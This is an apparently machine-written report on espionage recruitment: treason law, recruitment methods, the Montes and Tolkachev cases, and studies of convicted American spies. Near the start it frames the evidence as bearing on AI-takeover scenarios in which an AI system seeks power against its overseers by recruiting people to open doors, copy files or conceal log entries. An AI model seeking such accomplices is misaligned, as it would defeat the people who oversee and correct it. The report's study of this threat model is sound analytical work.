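# How Hard It Is to Obtain Treason: The Record of Espionage Recruitment

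## What counts as treason, and what the record of spying can measure

Espionage recruitment means persuading people to betray a state or organisation that trusts them, usually by handing its secrets to a rival. Burkett (2013), in *Rethinking and Old Approach*, writes that almost anyone in the clandestine service of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would describe the job as recruiting spies to steal secrets and conduct covert action, and that this has changed little since the agency's wartime forerunner opened in June 1942. Other countries' services do the same work, and trial papers, memoirs, archives and studies of convicted spies provide a long but patchy record of it. That record bears on how often someone who set out to obtain knowing betrayal from people in positions of trust would succeed, how soon, and how long the betrayal would last before discovery.

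People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have a reason to ask how hard it is to recruit traitors. In some of the scenarios that worry them, an AI system seeks power against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and at some point it needs a person to open a door, copy a file, or keep quiet about an odd entry in a log. If people who would knowingly do such things are scarce, slow to win over and prone to discovery, then needing their help limits the system. The evidence for this argument comes from human spying, and whether an AI system would face the same limits is a separate question from what that evidence shows.

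### Treason as a crime

The crime of treason covers very little of what spies do. The US Constitution confines it to levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". The same clause (annotated in Justia's *Levying War*) requires either a confession in open court or the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act for a conviction. Crane and Pearlstein, in *Treason Clause*, trace this narrowness to the framers' fear of governments that had used treason charges to silence political opponents.

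The Supreme Court has read both halves of the definition narrowly. In 1807 it dismissed charges against two associates of Aaron Burr, the former vice president accused of plotting to overthrow the government in New Orleans. It held that recruiting troops and drawing up plans is not levying war until men have assembled to carry the plans out. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945) the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had met a German soldier sent secretly into the country during the Second World War. Nobody disputed the meeting, but it did not by itself show that Cramer had helped the enemy. The accused must both aid the enemy and intend the betrayal.

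For spies, though, the most important word is "enemies". Vladeck (2017) argues that it requires at least an armed conflict. In one Second World War prosecution, a federal court threw out the parts of a treason charge that concerned help to Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1940, because Germany did not become an enemy under the statute until December 1941. By that standard, an American who spied for the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War did not commit treason, since the two countries were never at war. This excludes many spies from the clause. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study of 209 Americans for a US Defense Department research centre, calls the Soviet Union the main customer for American espionage until its collapse.

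Prosecutors have had little reason to charge treason even where the charge might fit. Crane argues that this is because other charges became available, not because *Cramer* made treason too hard to prove, which is the usual explanation. The government brought nearly a dozen treason cases after that judgment and won nearly all of them. But *Cramer* also left Congress free to create offences without the clause's special safeguards, and an appeals court confirmed this in 1952 in the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The Rosenbergs had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit espionage while freely calling them traitors. The court rejected the couple's argument that this was a treason conviction without treason's protections. Since 1954 a grand jury has indicted only one person for treason, Adam Gadahn, who appeared in al-Qaeda propaganda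 videos, and a drone strike killed him before he could stand trial. Pearlstein is less comfortable with using other charges in place of treason, pointing out that the *Cramer* court also warned Congress against escaping the two-witness rule by merely renaming the offence. No court has settled how far that warning reaches.

Many spies are not even convicted of espionage. According to Herbig, prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser charge because they want the spy's information, because they lack evidence that some espionage statutes require, or because a trial would reveal secrets and investigative methods in open court. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to a man he believed represented China but who worked for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Orr pleaded guilty to retaining stolen government property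 and received 37 months in prison. Other spies have pleaded guilty to acting as unregistered agents of a foreign government or to storing classified documents improperly.

Cases from November 2026 are similar. *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) reports that Sergeant Jian Zhao admitted conspiring to transfer national defense information and faces up to ten years in prison. In the same month, British police arrested a US Army lieutenant colonel, attached to a NATO headquarters in England, on suspicion of spying for Russia. *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia* (Nieberg, 2026) lists the suspected offences as obtaining or disclosing protected information and assisting a foreign intelligence service. *US military takes custody of American soldier accused of spying for Russia* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was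 in American custody a week later. The allegations against him remain unproven and do not include treason.

Britain's treason law is much older and is used about as rarely. The *Treason Act 1351*, still in force, covers plotting the monarch's death, levying war against the monarch in the realm, and adhering to the monarch's enemies by giving them "Aid and Comfort", a phrase that reappears in the American clause. The accused must also owe allegiance to the Crown. In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Changing Times, Changing Treason?* (2019), the barrister Jonathan Hall describes how a court stretched that requirement to cover William Joyce, who broadcast for Nazi Germany as "Lord Haw-Haw". Joyce was an American citizen, but he had obtained a British passport by false pretences, and the court held that the passport gave him the Crown's protection and so bound him to allegiance.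 His execution in 1946 was the last for treason, as Doing History in Public's *Treason law in England from 1351 to the present* (2025) notes, although the death penalty for it remained until 1998.

Proposals to revive the charge have not succeeded so far. Hall objected in 2019 that a treason trial might hand a terrorist a badge of honour, and he observed that the authorities had mostly charged members of the Irish Republican Army with murder and other ordinary or terrorist crimes, not treason. The UK government's *Legislation to counter state threats* justified delay on the grounds that reform would require working through every treason statute back to 1351, and that modern legislation already covers many of the same harms.

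British espionage law also had a problem with the word "enemy". Under the Official Secrets Act 1911, prosecutors had to show that the information was useful to an enemy, which a court in 2024 took to include any state posing an active threat to national security. Morris describes in *Defending Britain from Beijing* how the case against Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, collapsed in autumn 2025 after officials would not describe China in those terms. Both men had denied spying. The National Security Act 2023 replaces "enemy" with a test of whether the accused acted for a foreign power, or meant to benefit one, friendly or not.

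A count of treason convictions would therefore measure almost nothing. This report uses the word more loosely, to mean knowingly helping an adversary against a state or body to which one owes loyalty. This definition covers both the Rosenbergs and an employee who sells an employer's designs to a foreign government.

### Officers, agents and the people who catch them

An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. Anna Reyl designs sonar at a naval shipyard and can open the drawings for a new submarine. Her *access* is what she can reach or do through her post, her clearance and her colleagues. At a trade fair she meets Pavel Orn, who is officially a commercial attaché at a foreign embassy but is really an *intelligence officer* (also called a case officer or handler), a salaried employee of his country's intelligence service whose job is to find, recruit and direct agents. He takes her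 to lunch on and off for fourteen months, then asks her to bring him the drawings for money, a request called the *pitch*.

Reyl agrees, and two weeks later she hands over the first drawing. She is now an *agent*, a person who betrays secrets or acts for a foreign service, and because Orn approached her, she is a *recruit*. (American newspapers also call FBI staff "agents", but here the word always means the person who betrays.) That same spring, a draughtsman down the corridor who is deep in debt pushes a letter through the embassy's door, offering to sell similar papers. Nobody had approached him, so he is a *volunteer*, or walk-in. The shipyard's security staff and the country's security service are looking for people like these two. Their work is part of *counterintelligence*, which means finding, stopping or misleading an opponent's agents and officers. Three years after the first delivery,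 somebody notices how much Reyl prints after hours, and the police arrest her.

### Yield, time and survival

The example contains three quantities. *Yield* is the number of agents gained per person approached. If Orn had also cultivated nine other engineers without success, his yield would be one in ten. But if he had pitched only four of the ten, his success rate per pitch would be one in four. Both figures describe the same work, so a quoted rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an approach. *Time* runs from first contact to first betrayal, which in Reyl's case took fourteen months and two weeks. *Survival* runs from first betrayal to exposure, which for her was three years. The draughtsman does not count toward yield because he was never a target, but he will have a survival time if he delivers.

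The three also affect one another. A low yield means more approaches for each agent recruited, and anyone who refuses may report the conversation. An officer can try to reduce that danger by spending more time on each target before the pitch.

The evidence for each quantity is different and incomplete. It is weakest for yield, because measuring yield requires counting failures. A service has little reason to publish its failures, and a person who turned down an approach, or never recognised it as one, may tell nobody. Evidence on time comes from case files, memoirs and court records, which mostly describe recruitments that worked.

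Survival has the best data, thanks to studies of convicted spies, but those data omit agents who have never been exposed. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly cases the authorities have not made public and others that nobody has uncovered. If the missing agents are the ones who lasted longest, an average based on exposed agents will be too short. Herbig's 209 people include some who defected, died or received immunity before any conviction, as long as there was clear evidence that they had committed or attempted espionage. They also include people whom investigators stopped before they had passed anything, so survival for these people can't be measured from a completed betrayal.

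Less data is available for Britain. Hall (2025), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, found no official statistics on the new powers against foreign states comparable to those on terrorism. Officials worried that such figures might reveal the country's capabilities. Hall recommended that the government at least set a date for publishing some.

### What the recruiter asks for

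All three quantities should depend on what the recruiter wants done. The least demanding requests are for paid favours that look harmless. In Hall's two examples, a foreign business contact asks someone to get binoculars for birdwatching near a military airfield, and someone discreetly finds an embassy official a flat, which then serves as a safe house. If the person has no idea what the favour is for, it is not treason in the sense used here. The 2023 Act also covers people who "ought reasonably to know" whom they are helping, and Hall worries that it will catch the naïve.

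At the next level, the agent knows whom the work is for but handles nothing secret. Herbig describes people in the United States whom foreign governments engaged to collect publicly available information and spy on immigrant communities. The level above that is passing secrets, which is what most people mean by spying. Sabotage and violence go further still. The Home Office's *National Security Act Factsheet* (2023) lists sabotage among the threats behind the new law, and Hall cites the failed Iranian bomb plot in Paris in 2018 as proof that even accredited diplomats can be involved in such violence.

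Most of the record concerns passing secrets. What Herbig calls classic espionage, the transmission of controlled national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 94 per cent of the Americans in the study who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 95 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 78 per cent of those who began from 1990 to 2015. This is partly because the study's criteria for inclusion concern gathering and passing information, so a saboteur who stole no secrets would not appear in it.

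So figures for yield, time and survival mostly describe people who had access to something they could copy or carry. They may be a poor guide to recruiting someone to disable a power station, and it is not clear whether they overstate or understate the difficulty. Sabotage is more serious and its harm more obvious, which ought to make refusals more common. But it may take one night, and a person who does it once does not have to keep up a double life for years.

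## How an intelligence service recruits an agent, and how long it takes

Pavel Orn's fourteen months of lunches with Anna Reyl are fictional, but CIA trainers would recognise the sequence he followed. They teach recruitment as a six-step cycle. In Burkett's account, the officer spots someone who could be useful, assesses that person, develops a relationship, makes the pitch, trains and handles the new agent, and finally either passes the agent to another officer or breaks off contact.

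The agency's wartime forerunner, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), worked with much less. Its preliminary training school did not cover recruitment, and its advanced school devoted two of its fifty blocks of instruction to recruiting and handling agents. Officers did receive a checklist, which advised them to look first among people who already passed them information, and to learn a candidate's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching him. They were then to sound him out "by half-suggestions", let him make the first concrete proposal, and keep a way out in case he refused. The list ended, in capital letters, with an instruction not to try to buy people. Burkett writes that this advice lost much of its force in the Cold War.

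### Before the pitch

Spotting means finding people who can supply what analysts or policymakers want to know. An officer can easily waste months on someone friendly and willing who has no access. The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks*, a set of notes on a KGB manual, puts access first. Its ideal candidate is a foreign ministry official who sees coded telegrams and doubts the future of capitalism. An officer can also pick people who have no access yet but may get it, which adds the time they need to find the right job.

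During assessment, the officer checks that the candidate's access is real and starts to work out what might motivate the person and whether he or she could cope with a secret life. The fullest records of this step come from East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, whose files became public after the state collapsed. Its officers were supposed to test each candidate's suitability, honesty and reliability, but often didn't. *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (Müller-Enbergs, 2023) describes a 1973 study by the ministry's own law school, which found that officers had properly judged reliability and honesty in only 15 per cent of the cases it examined. Four in five assessments listed outward facts about the candidate but did not cover his or her state of mind. The study also found that in 35 per cent of the cases where a candidate had refused, the file held nothing an officer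 could have used to persuade him or her. Some refusals may therefore have been due as much to poor preparation as to loyalty.

Developing the relationship usually takes most of the officer's effort. Burkett describes the officer moving from associate to friend, then to sounding board and confidant. A small favour, such as help with a visa, creates a sense of obligation and a reason to meet again. Later the officer makes a small request, typically for the office's internal telephone directory, which is not public but not very sensitive either. A person who has handed it over will find the next request harder to refuse. The officer also learns from the response whether the person will take instructions.

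The first step in recruitment can look modest, as a case from the Stasi files shows. For *The Stasi Legacy*, Barbara Miller (1997) interviewed ten former informers and read the files on eight of them. One, whom she calls by his cover name "Rolf", cared about the environment and often visited a nature area beside a Soviet training ground. Officers asked whether he had noticed anything odd there. He mentioned cars driving where they should not have been, and they said this was just the sort of information they needed. Later they wanted reports on his acquaintances, and he eventually broke off contact.

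A longer development is not always safer for the officer, because every extra meeting gives the target another chance to talk. Viktor Suvorov, a defector from Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), made this point in a passage reproduced on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. He wrote that the gradual approach involves meetings "over many months", during which the target may tell his wife about his charming new friend at the Soviet embassy. What the GRU called the crash approach involves a single contact, after which the new agent has his own reasons to keep quiet. According to the notes on the KGB manual, gradual involvement works better for some people and a direct offer for others.

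### The pitch and what follows it

The pitch itself may take no longer than a dinner. Burkett advises presenting it as a passing chance for the target to act on beliefs he or she has already expressed, and CIA instructors tell officers to describe the benefits first. If the target refuses and reports the pitch, the officer may lose his cover.

The Stasi could control the first approach more tightly because it recruited most of its informers at home. A 1973 survey of sixty of its divisions, which Miller cites, found that officers made first contact in person in 34 per cent of cases and by written appointment in 33 per cent, and used the telephone or third parties in the rest. Most people who received a letter thought they were going to see the ordinary police. This pretence gave them no time to prepare a refusal or tell anyone where they were going. But around 1960 officials noticed that a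 number of people had fled to West Germany soon after being approached, including some who would never otherwise have thought of leaving. An internal report blamed officers who had used compromising material to force an agreement, and urged them not to recruit so many people so fast.

After an agent agrees to spy, the officer must train and handle them to get information. The agent has to learn how to collect material and how to reach meetings unobserved, while still doing well enough at work to keep the job that provides access. Burkett writes that many agents burn out or break down. Others stop producing information, or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact for the safety of both.

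A change of officer can undo part of the earlier work. Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years at the CIA, writes in *The art of agent-running* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the recruiting officer usually leaves before the agent does, and that agents often have second thoughts then. One agent told Polymeropoulos that he was really spying for him, not for the US government. The new officer then has to rebuild much of the trust, and that time isn't counted in the length of a recruitment.

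### The published timings

Figures for the whole process are scarce. Müller-Enbergs, who worked for many years in the Stasi archive, writes that the formal investigation of a candidate could be quick but "usually took a year or more". Miller writes that it took months or even years for a candidate to become an informer. The Stasi first took an interest in "Rolf" in 1973 and at one stage suspected him of being a spy. He became a candidate in 1983 and an informer in 1986. A woman with the cover name "Sonnenblume" agreed in a single night, after officers took her off a train as she returned from the West, questioned her about a friend's planned escape and threatened her with prosecution until she signed.

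These timings are a poor measure of how hard treason is to obtain. Most Stasi informers reported on friends and colleagues to their own government, so they betrayed people who trusted them but did not help an adversary against their state. Also, officers spent much of the year or more checking the candidate before he knew that anyone was considering him, so that time does not reflect his reluctance.

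A Stasi dissertation of 1967, which Müller-Enbergs also describes, comes closer to measuring reluctance. Its author surveyed informers in the Potsdam district and found that 50 per cent remembered having doubts at the start, and almost half had felt fear, stress or inhibition when officers asked them. By the time of the survey, only 29 per cent still had doubts. The dissertation does not give the number of people questioned, and all of them had agreed to work for an organisation they had good reason to fear. Still, it suggests that hesitation was common even among people who agreed, and that much of it wore off.

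For foreign agents there is only Suvorov's "many months" and a scattering of individual cases. Two American cases have unusually full dates.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was a paralegal at the US Department of Justice who took a master's course at Johns Hopkins University between 1982 and 1984. She strongly objected to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and said so to other students. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that in the summer of 1984 a fellow student made a "soft pitch", asking whether Montes would meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. In December the two women went to New York to meet the friends, who were in fact one Cuban intelligence officer. Over dinner Montes "unhesitatingly agreed" to help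 Nicaragua by working through the Cubans.

In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba via Madrid and Prague. In June she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and in September she started there as an analyst. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

American prosecutors have identified the fellow student as Marta Rita Velazquez. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* alleges that she had been conspiring with the Cubans since about 1983, helping them find and assess Americans who held sensitive posts or might one day hold them. Prosecutors say she introduced Montes to the officer in New York, went with her to Cuba and helped her get the DIA job. Velazquez has lived outside the United States since 2002, and these remain allegations. The Washington Post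 quotes the indictment as saying that she kept up the friendship "in order to facilitate the recruitment". RANE's *The Cuban Spy Network in the U.S. Government* (2013) dates the start of the friendship to 1984. If that is right, spotting, assessing, developing and pitching Montes took less than a year in all.

Montes agreed to help the Cubans before she had much access to secrets. At the Department of Justice she could see particular classified papers only when her duties required it, and most of them were historical. She always denied that the Cubans sent her to the DIA, but during plea negotiations her lawyer stated that they had steered her towards the agency and helped with the application. Nine months passed between her agreement and her first day in a post where she could do serious damage, which was longer than the interval between the soft pitch and the dinner.

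Her handlers then met her in the Washington area every two or three weeks from about January 1986 until late 1998, usually in restaurants. She adapted to several handlers in the first few years. She also set terms, memorising what she read so she would never have to carry papers out of the building, and refusing to seek information outside her own field. In about 1988, when she parted ways with a close friend who also worked for Cuba, the Cubans took special care to assure her that they still trusted her.

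### Adolf Tolkachev

Adolf Tolkachev, who designed military radar at a Moscow research institute, volunteered to spy for the CIA and spent more than a year trying to get it to answer. The sequence below comes from *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), by a retired CIA officer who drew on the agency's operational files.

| Date | What Tolkachev did | What the CIA did |
|---|---|---|
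| January 1977 | Handed a note to the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station | Headquarters decided not to reply |
| February 1977 | Dropped two more notes into the chief's car | The chief asked to respond; headquarters refused |
| May 1977 | Banged on the chief's car | The chief ignored him |
| December 1977 | Sent a letter with two pages on aircraft electronics | A new chief wanted to reply; headquarters refused in early January |
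| 16 February 1978 | Passed more intelligence and most of his telephone number | Headquarters agreed; an officer rang twice, but his wife answered |
| 1 March 1978 | Handed over 11 pages, with his name, address and employer | An officer spoke to him by telephone on 5 March |
| August–September 1978 | Collected instructions from a hiding place and posted three letters in secret writing | Senior managers accepted him as genuine |
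| 1 January 1979 | Delivered 91 pages of notes | An officer met him for the first time |

Tolkachev's recruitment took eleven months from first contact to the first delivery of secrets, and almost two years from first contact to the first meeting. He never needed persuading during that time.

CIA headquarters had several reasons to hold back. The KGB regularly sent out false volunteers, known as dangles, to expel the officers who responded and learn how the CIA operated. In early 1977 the CIA had other operations under way in Moscow, and the incoming secretary of state was about to visit. A year later the Soviet government had just expelled an American official, and the CIA had withdrawn two of its officers during 1977. Headquarters also judged that the December sample, though interesting, would not do the Soviet Union "grave damage", apparently its standard for taking the risk. By luck,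 the Pentagon sent a memo in February 1978 asking for the kind of information Tolkachev was offering.

His own precautions caused some of the delay. He would not put his name in the early notes because he did not know who would handle them, and without a name the CIA could not check him. He called this a vicious circle. To get around it, he wrote down all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing one of the missing digits, while the CIA chief's wife drove past.

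Setting up communication with Tolkachev took much of 1978. More than five months passed between the first telephone conversation and the delivery of instructions, which the CIA hid in a dirty workman's mitten near his flat. The Moscow chief had wanted to meet him, but headquarters thought it safer to begin with secret writing. Before any contact, the officer had to make sure nobody was following him, which could take hours and might force him to abandon the plan. Several officers had to know the case so that whoever was free of surveillance on a given day could go. Other problems continued without delaying deliveries. Almost all the film from Tolkachev's first camera was unreadable, and the two sides did not agree on his pay until May 1980.

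### Whose delay it was

Soviet officers were just as wary of volunteers. Ivan Serov, then head of the GRU, complained about this in *Work With Walk-ins* (Serov, 1962), a lecture to his own officers. Until recently, he wrote, most of them had assumed that every offer was a provocation, turned it down, and told Moscow only when it was too late to correct a mistake. They had some reason to be suspicious, because most of the people who regularly came to Soviet embassies brought worthless "inventions" or documents, and the host country's counterintelligence sent some of them to see which officials would accept their offers.

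Serov wanted his officers to test volunteers instead. In 1960 one embassy received an anonymous letter with a telephone number. Officers identified the writer, rang to arrange a meeting and then intercepted him on the way, so that anyone listening to the call could not watch them talk. A week later he brought secret documents, which proved valuable. When a man who turned out to be a gambler offered papers from a military establishment, officers first watched the agreed meeting place from a distance to see whether he came alone. No test was conclusive, since an opponent might give up several real documents to make a trap convincing. Testing was also risky. The GRU had to drop a promising aviation specialist after repeated telephone calls and visits to the air attaché apparently drew attention to him.

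Serov's cases moved much faster than Tolkachev's, perhaps because his officers were working in Western cities and not under KGB surveillance in Moscow. Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel who became one of the CIA's most famous agents, also struggled to get recruited there in 1960. He spent months passing letters to two American students and two businessmen, one Canadian and one British, before Western intelligence took him on.

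Services had reason to fear that volunteers were plants. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, Cuba ran a highly effective programme of double agents against American intelligence from 1978 until a Cuban officer defected in 1987. But excessive caution could also lose a service a real source. KGB officers once turned away Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, when he offered them the agency's secrets. In The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed*, Oleg Kalugin, who headed counterintelligence for the KGB's foreign branch, recalls cursing them when Agee went to the Cubans instead. When a service did respond at once, recruitment could be very fast. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell some information once, for $50,000. Burkett recounts how the KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, stressed that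 his safety was the KGB's main concern, and got from him a list of virtually every CIA agent in the Soviet Union.

So the length of a recruitment is a poor measure of resistance to treason unless the target's delays are separated from the recruiter's. In Tolkachev's case, the CIA caused nearly all the delay after January 1977, apart from his understandable refusal to sign his first notes. Montes might have been reluctant during the half year between the soft pitch and the dinner, but nothing in the inspectors' account suggests that she was. Both were unusually willing, however, and more of the delay would come from a target whom an officer had to win over slowly.

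Even then the two kinds of delay can be hard to tell apart. An officer may postpone a pitch because the target seems unready or because the officer does not yet trust the target, and an outsider reading the file might see the same run of lunches in both cases. A target may also be reluctant about something other than the betrayal. Serov describes a man who brought a genuine NATO document to his first meeting but wanted to sell item by item, with no lasting tie. He was willing to commit treason from the start, but it took time to turn him into a regular agent, which the officer did by taking an interest in his family.

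Volunteers do most of their hesitating before they contact anyone, so it is recorded only if they mention it later. Tolkachev told the CIA in April 1979 that he had made up his mind five or six years earlier but had waited for his son to grow up, because he knew what his family would face if the KGB caught him. By that account, about three years passed between his decision and the note at the petrol station, longer than the CIA then took to meet him.

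## Who becomes a spy: volunteers, recruits and the studies of those convicted

More than half of the Americans in Herbig's study volunteered to spy. Tolkachev also volunteered, but he had to pursue the CIA for a year, which was unusual.

The study comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Pentagon founded it in 1986, a year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for 20 years. PERSEREC has kept a database of such cases ever since. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 people, and Herbig's is the fourth. For each person, coders filled in a fixed list of variables from newspaper stories, biographies and published case histories, then searched classified investigative files for missing details. Herbig groups people by when they began spying instead of when the authorities caught them, to see how the period might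 have affected their choice. Because there are so few cases, she uses only counts and percentages. Some information is still missing, especially for recent spies, and she does not know how much schooling 27 of the latest 67 had.

### Who made the first move

Herbig's data show who began it for all but two of the 209:

| Who began it | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
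| The spy volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited the spy | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
| A friend recruited the spy | 5 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| A relative recruited the spy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Volunteers made up 51 per cent of the first group, 64 per cent of the second and 59 per cent of the third, or 58 per cent over the whole period. Foreign services recruited 28 per cent over the whole period. Their share fell from 39 per cent in the first group to 20 per cent in the second, then rose to 24 per cent in the third.

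These categories overlap somewhat. Some people recruited by friends or relatives joined an existing spy ring. Walker brought in his son Michael, a Navy seaman, who testified that he spied "for the money and to please my father" (Charney and Irvin, *The Psychology of Espionage*, 2016). A friend may also be working for a foreign service, as Ana Montes's allegedly was, so a case like hers could go in either row.

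"Volunteer" is a broad label too. The latest group includes people who leaked secrets to the press. It also includes John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor who let a Chinese and an Iranian student work on drone research for the US Air Force despite a warning that this was illegal. Herbig discusses him among the volunteers, but he doesn't seem to have offered to spy for anyone. Such cases do not explain the overall result, though, because 57 per cent of the people in the two earlier groups were volunteers, and nearly everyone in those groups committed classic espionage.

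The most common way to volunteer was to telephone or walk into a foreign embassy. Fifty-eight people did this, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of likely embassies and tries to tap their telephones.

Nobody had to persuade these 120 people to spy. The foreign service only had to be easy to find and willing to accept them. A count of known traitors therefore greatly overstates what recruiters achieved, which complicates using the record to measure how hard treason is to obtain. These cases also show that a foreign service can obtain some treason without recruiting at all.

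But the buyer cannot choose what volunteers bring or when they come. A service that wants the drawings for one particular submarine might never get a volunteer from the right office. If it tries to recruit a named engineer instead, it can learn very little about its chances from the 120 volunteers. The 57 people whom foreign services recruited show only that this sometimes works. Volunteers also need to know whom to approach and how, so an organisation without embassies, or one that nobody knew was buying, could not expect many.

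Another reason for caution is that many volunteers failed. The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 before they had passed anything, and 29 of those 54 began in the 1980s, when a wave of young enlisted men tried to make money by spying. Herbig's table does not show how many of the 54 were volunteers. At the extreme, if all of them were, 66 volunteers and 87 recruits delivered something, and volunteers would make up 43 per cent of successful spies rather than 58. Foreign services would still have recruited only 37 per cent of successful spies, and friends and relatives the other 20 per cent.

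### A crisis and an opportunity

Counts of who made the first move do not explain people's motives. Walker's arrest also led to Project Slammer, in which American intelligence agencies questioned convicted spies in prison. According to Charney and Irvin, 30 of them at first agreed to hours of psychological testing and discussion, and the researchers also talked to people who had known them. In an internal CIA memorandum, *Project Slammer* (1988), officials passed on the research team's worry that journalists and independent researchers would interview the same prisoners and spoil the results. The officials suggested that the Justice Department or the Bureau of Prisons control such visits, but admitted that prisoners had a right to talk to whomever they liked.

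By the time of the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), the project had studied only men, most of them volunteers. They almost never thought of spying before they held a position of trust. When they began spying, they saw themselves as special and deserving, and not as bad people. Their situation was unsatisfactory, and their options seemed to keep narrowing until spying looked reasonable. Working out how to do it made them more inclined to do it. Finding that security rules were easy to get round encouraged them further, because they reasoned that information that really mattered would have been better protected.

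Charney, a psychiatrist, reached a similar view after joining the defence teams of three spies: Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, both of the FBI, and Brian Regan, a former Air Force sergeant. He traces the decision to spy to "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". He divides a spy's life into ten stages. In the first three, early experiences sensitise the person, stress builds up, and the person resolves the resulting crisis by spying. The next four are the period after recruitment, morning-after remorse, the active career and spells of dormancy. The last three are the time before arrest, the arrest and brooding in jail. Spying relieves the sense of failure at first, but the spy later feels trapped and lonely and comes to depend on the handler. Charney thinks the right incentive might persuade a spy to confess at certain stages.

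In her appendix, Herbig also distinguishes between a crisis and a trigger, an idea she takes from Terry Thompson, a CIA research psychologist. The crisis builds over months, and the trigger is a smaller event that prompts the person to act. Her example is someone going through an expensive divorce who is barely coping until one more lawyer's bill arrives.

In all these versions, three things have to coincide: a person who takes setbacks badly, a setback, and access to something worth selling. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, is a good example. He resented the terms of his early retirement in 1989, which was also his last chance to take classified documents. He took home papers about the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programmes and later tried to sell them for $100,000.

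Other spies fit this pattern less well. Montes decided to spy before she had much opportunity. Tolkachev waited years to act after making up his mind, and people in a crisis don't usually plan that far ahead.

### Common troubles, rare spies

The data behind the crisis account are weak. Herbig's data include a trigger for at most 39 of the 209 people, most often an immediate financial crisis or a conflict with someone. In the six months before they began spying, 68 people reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 started an affair. She warns that much of this information is missing, so a blank may mean only that nobody wrote about the person's finances.

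Hindsight could push the figures the other way. Once the FBI has arrested a spy, reporters and investigators search the person's finances and marriage for an explanation, but they don't examine the spy's colleagues in the same way. The interviews have a related problem, because prisoners have good reason to remember having had no other way out.

The list of possible crises is also very long. Herbig's includes a new marriage, a new partner and a house move. One of the workplace-threat studies she draws on adds births, promotions and graduations, since good news can unsettle people too. Most adults would qualify at some point. If only the person can define the sense of failure Charney describes, an outsider can hardly show that a given spy did not have it.

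Even a well-documented crisis would not help an investigator much, because so few people spy. Charney and Irvin compare the handful who do with the hundreds of thousands who hold clearances and never will. Suppose 500,000 people hold clearances and ten of them are spies. If a third of the spies are in debt, as in Herbig's data, that makes about three. If one in ten of the others is also in debt, which is a guess, there are about 50,000 honest debtors. An investigator who looked at every debtor would find one spy for roughly every 17,000 people, which is three times better than picking names at random but still impractical. If a third of the honest employees were in debt too, debt would not help identify spies at all.

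Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how common debt is among people in similar jobs who did not spy, and these studies mostly lack that comparison group. Slammer's subjects were convicted spies. Herbig describes a 2006 study by Band and colleagues that compared spies with people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Both groups tended to have experienced stressful events before their offenses. That may reveal something about offenders, but it can't show how many people experience similar stress and commit neither offense.

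When Herbig does compare spies with the wider population, her findings sometimes become less striking. For example, the share of spies who were separated or divorced when they began rose from 6 per cent in the first group to 15 per cent in the third, but she attributes this to the rise in divorce among Americans generally.

Her figures on sex are more informative. Only 18 of the 209 were women. About four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets, so men have more opportunity to spy. But if access alone explained the difference, women would make up about a fifth of the spies rather than 9 per cent. Herbig suggests that the rest of the gap reflects men's greater tendency to commit crimes and take risks. The comparison is rough, since the proportion of women in such jobs must have changed considerably since 1947, but it does separate access from something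 else about the person, and no similar comparison exists for debt or personal failure.

Charney and Irvin take the objection seriously, citing Carson Eoyang's 1994 argument that any personality screening will reject many people who would never have spied and pass some who will. Eoyang observed that spies and "heroic patriots may share similar personal characteristics". A taste for risk may attract someone to intelligence work and later make betrayal exciting.

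The crisis account may well describe what led many spies to act, and access is a requirement almost by definition, but the account has not been shown to predict who will spy. Recruiters face the same difficulty. An officer who cultivates engineers because they are in debt may choose better than at random, but he should still expect most of them never to betray anything.

### Who gets into the samples

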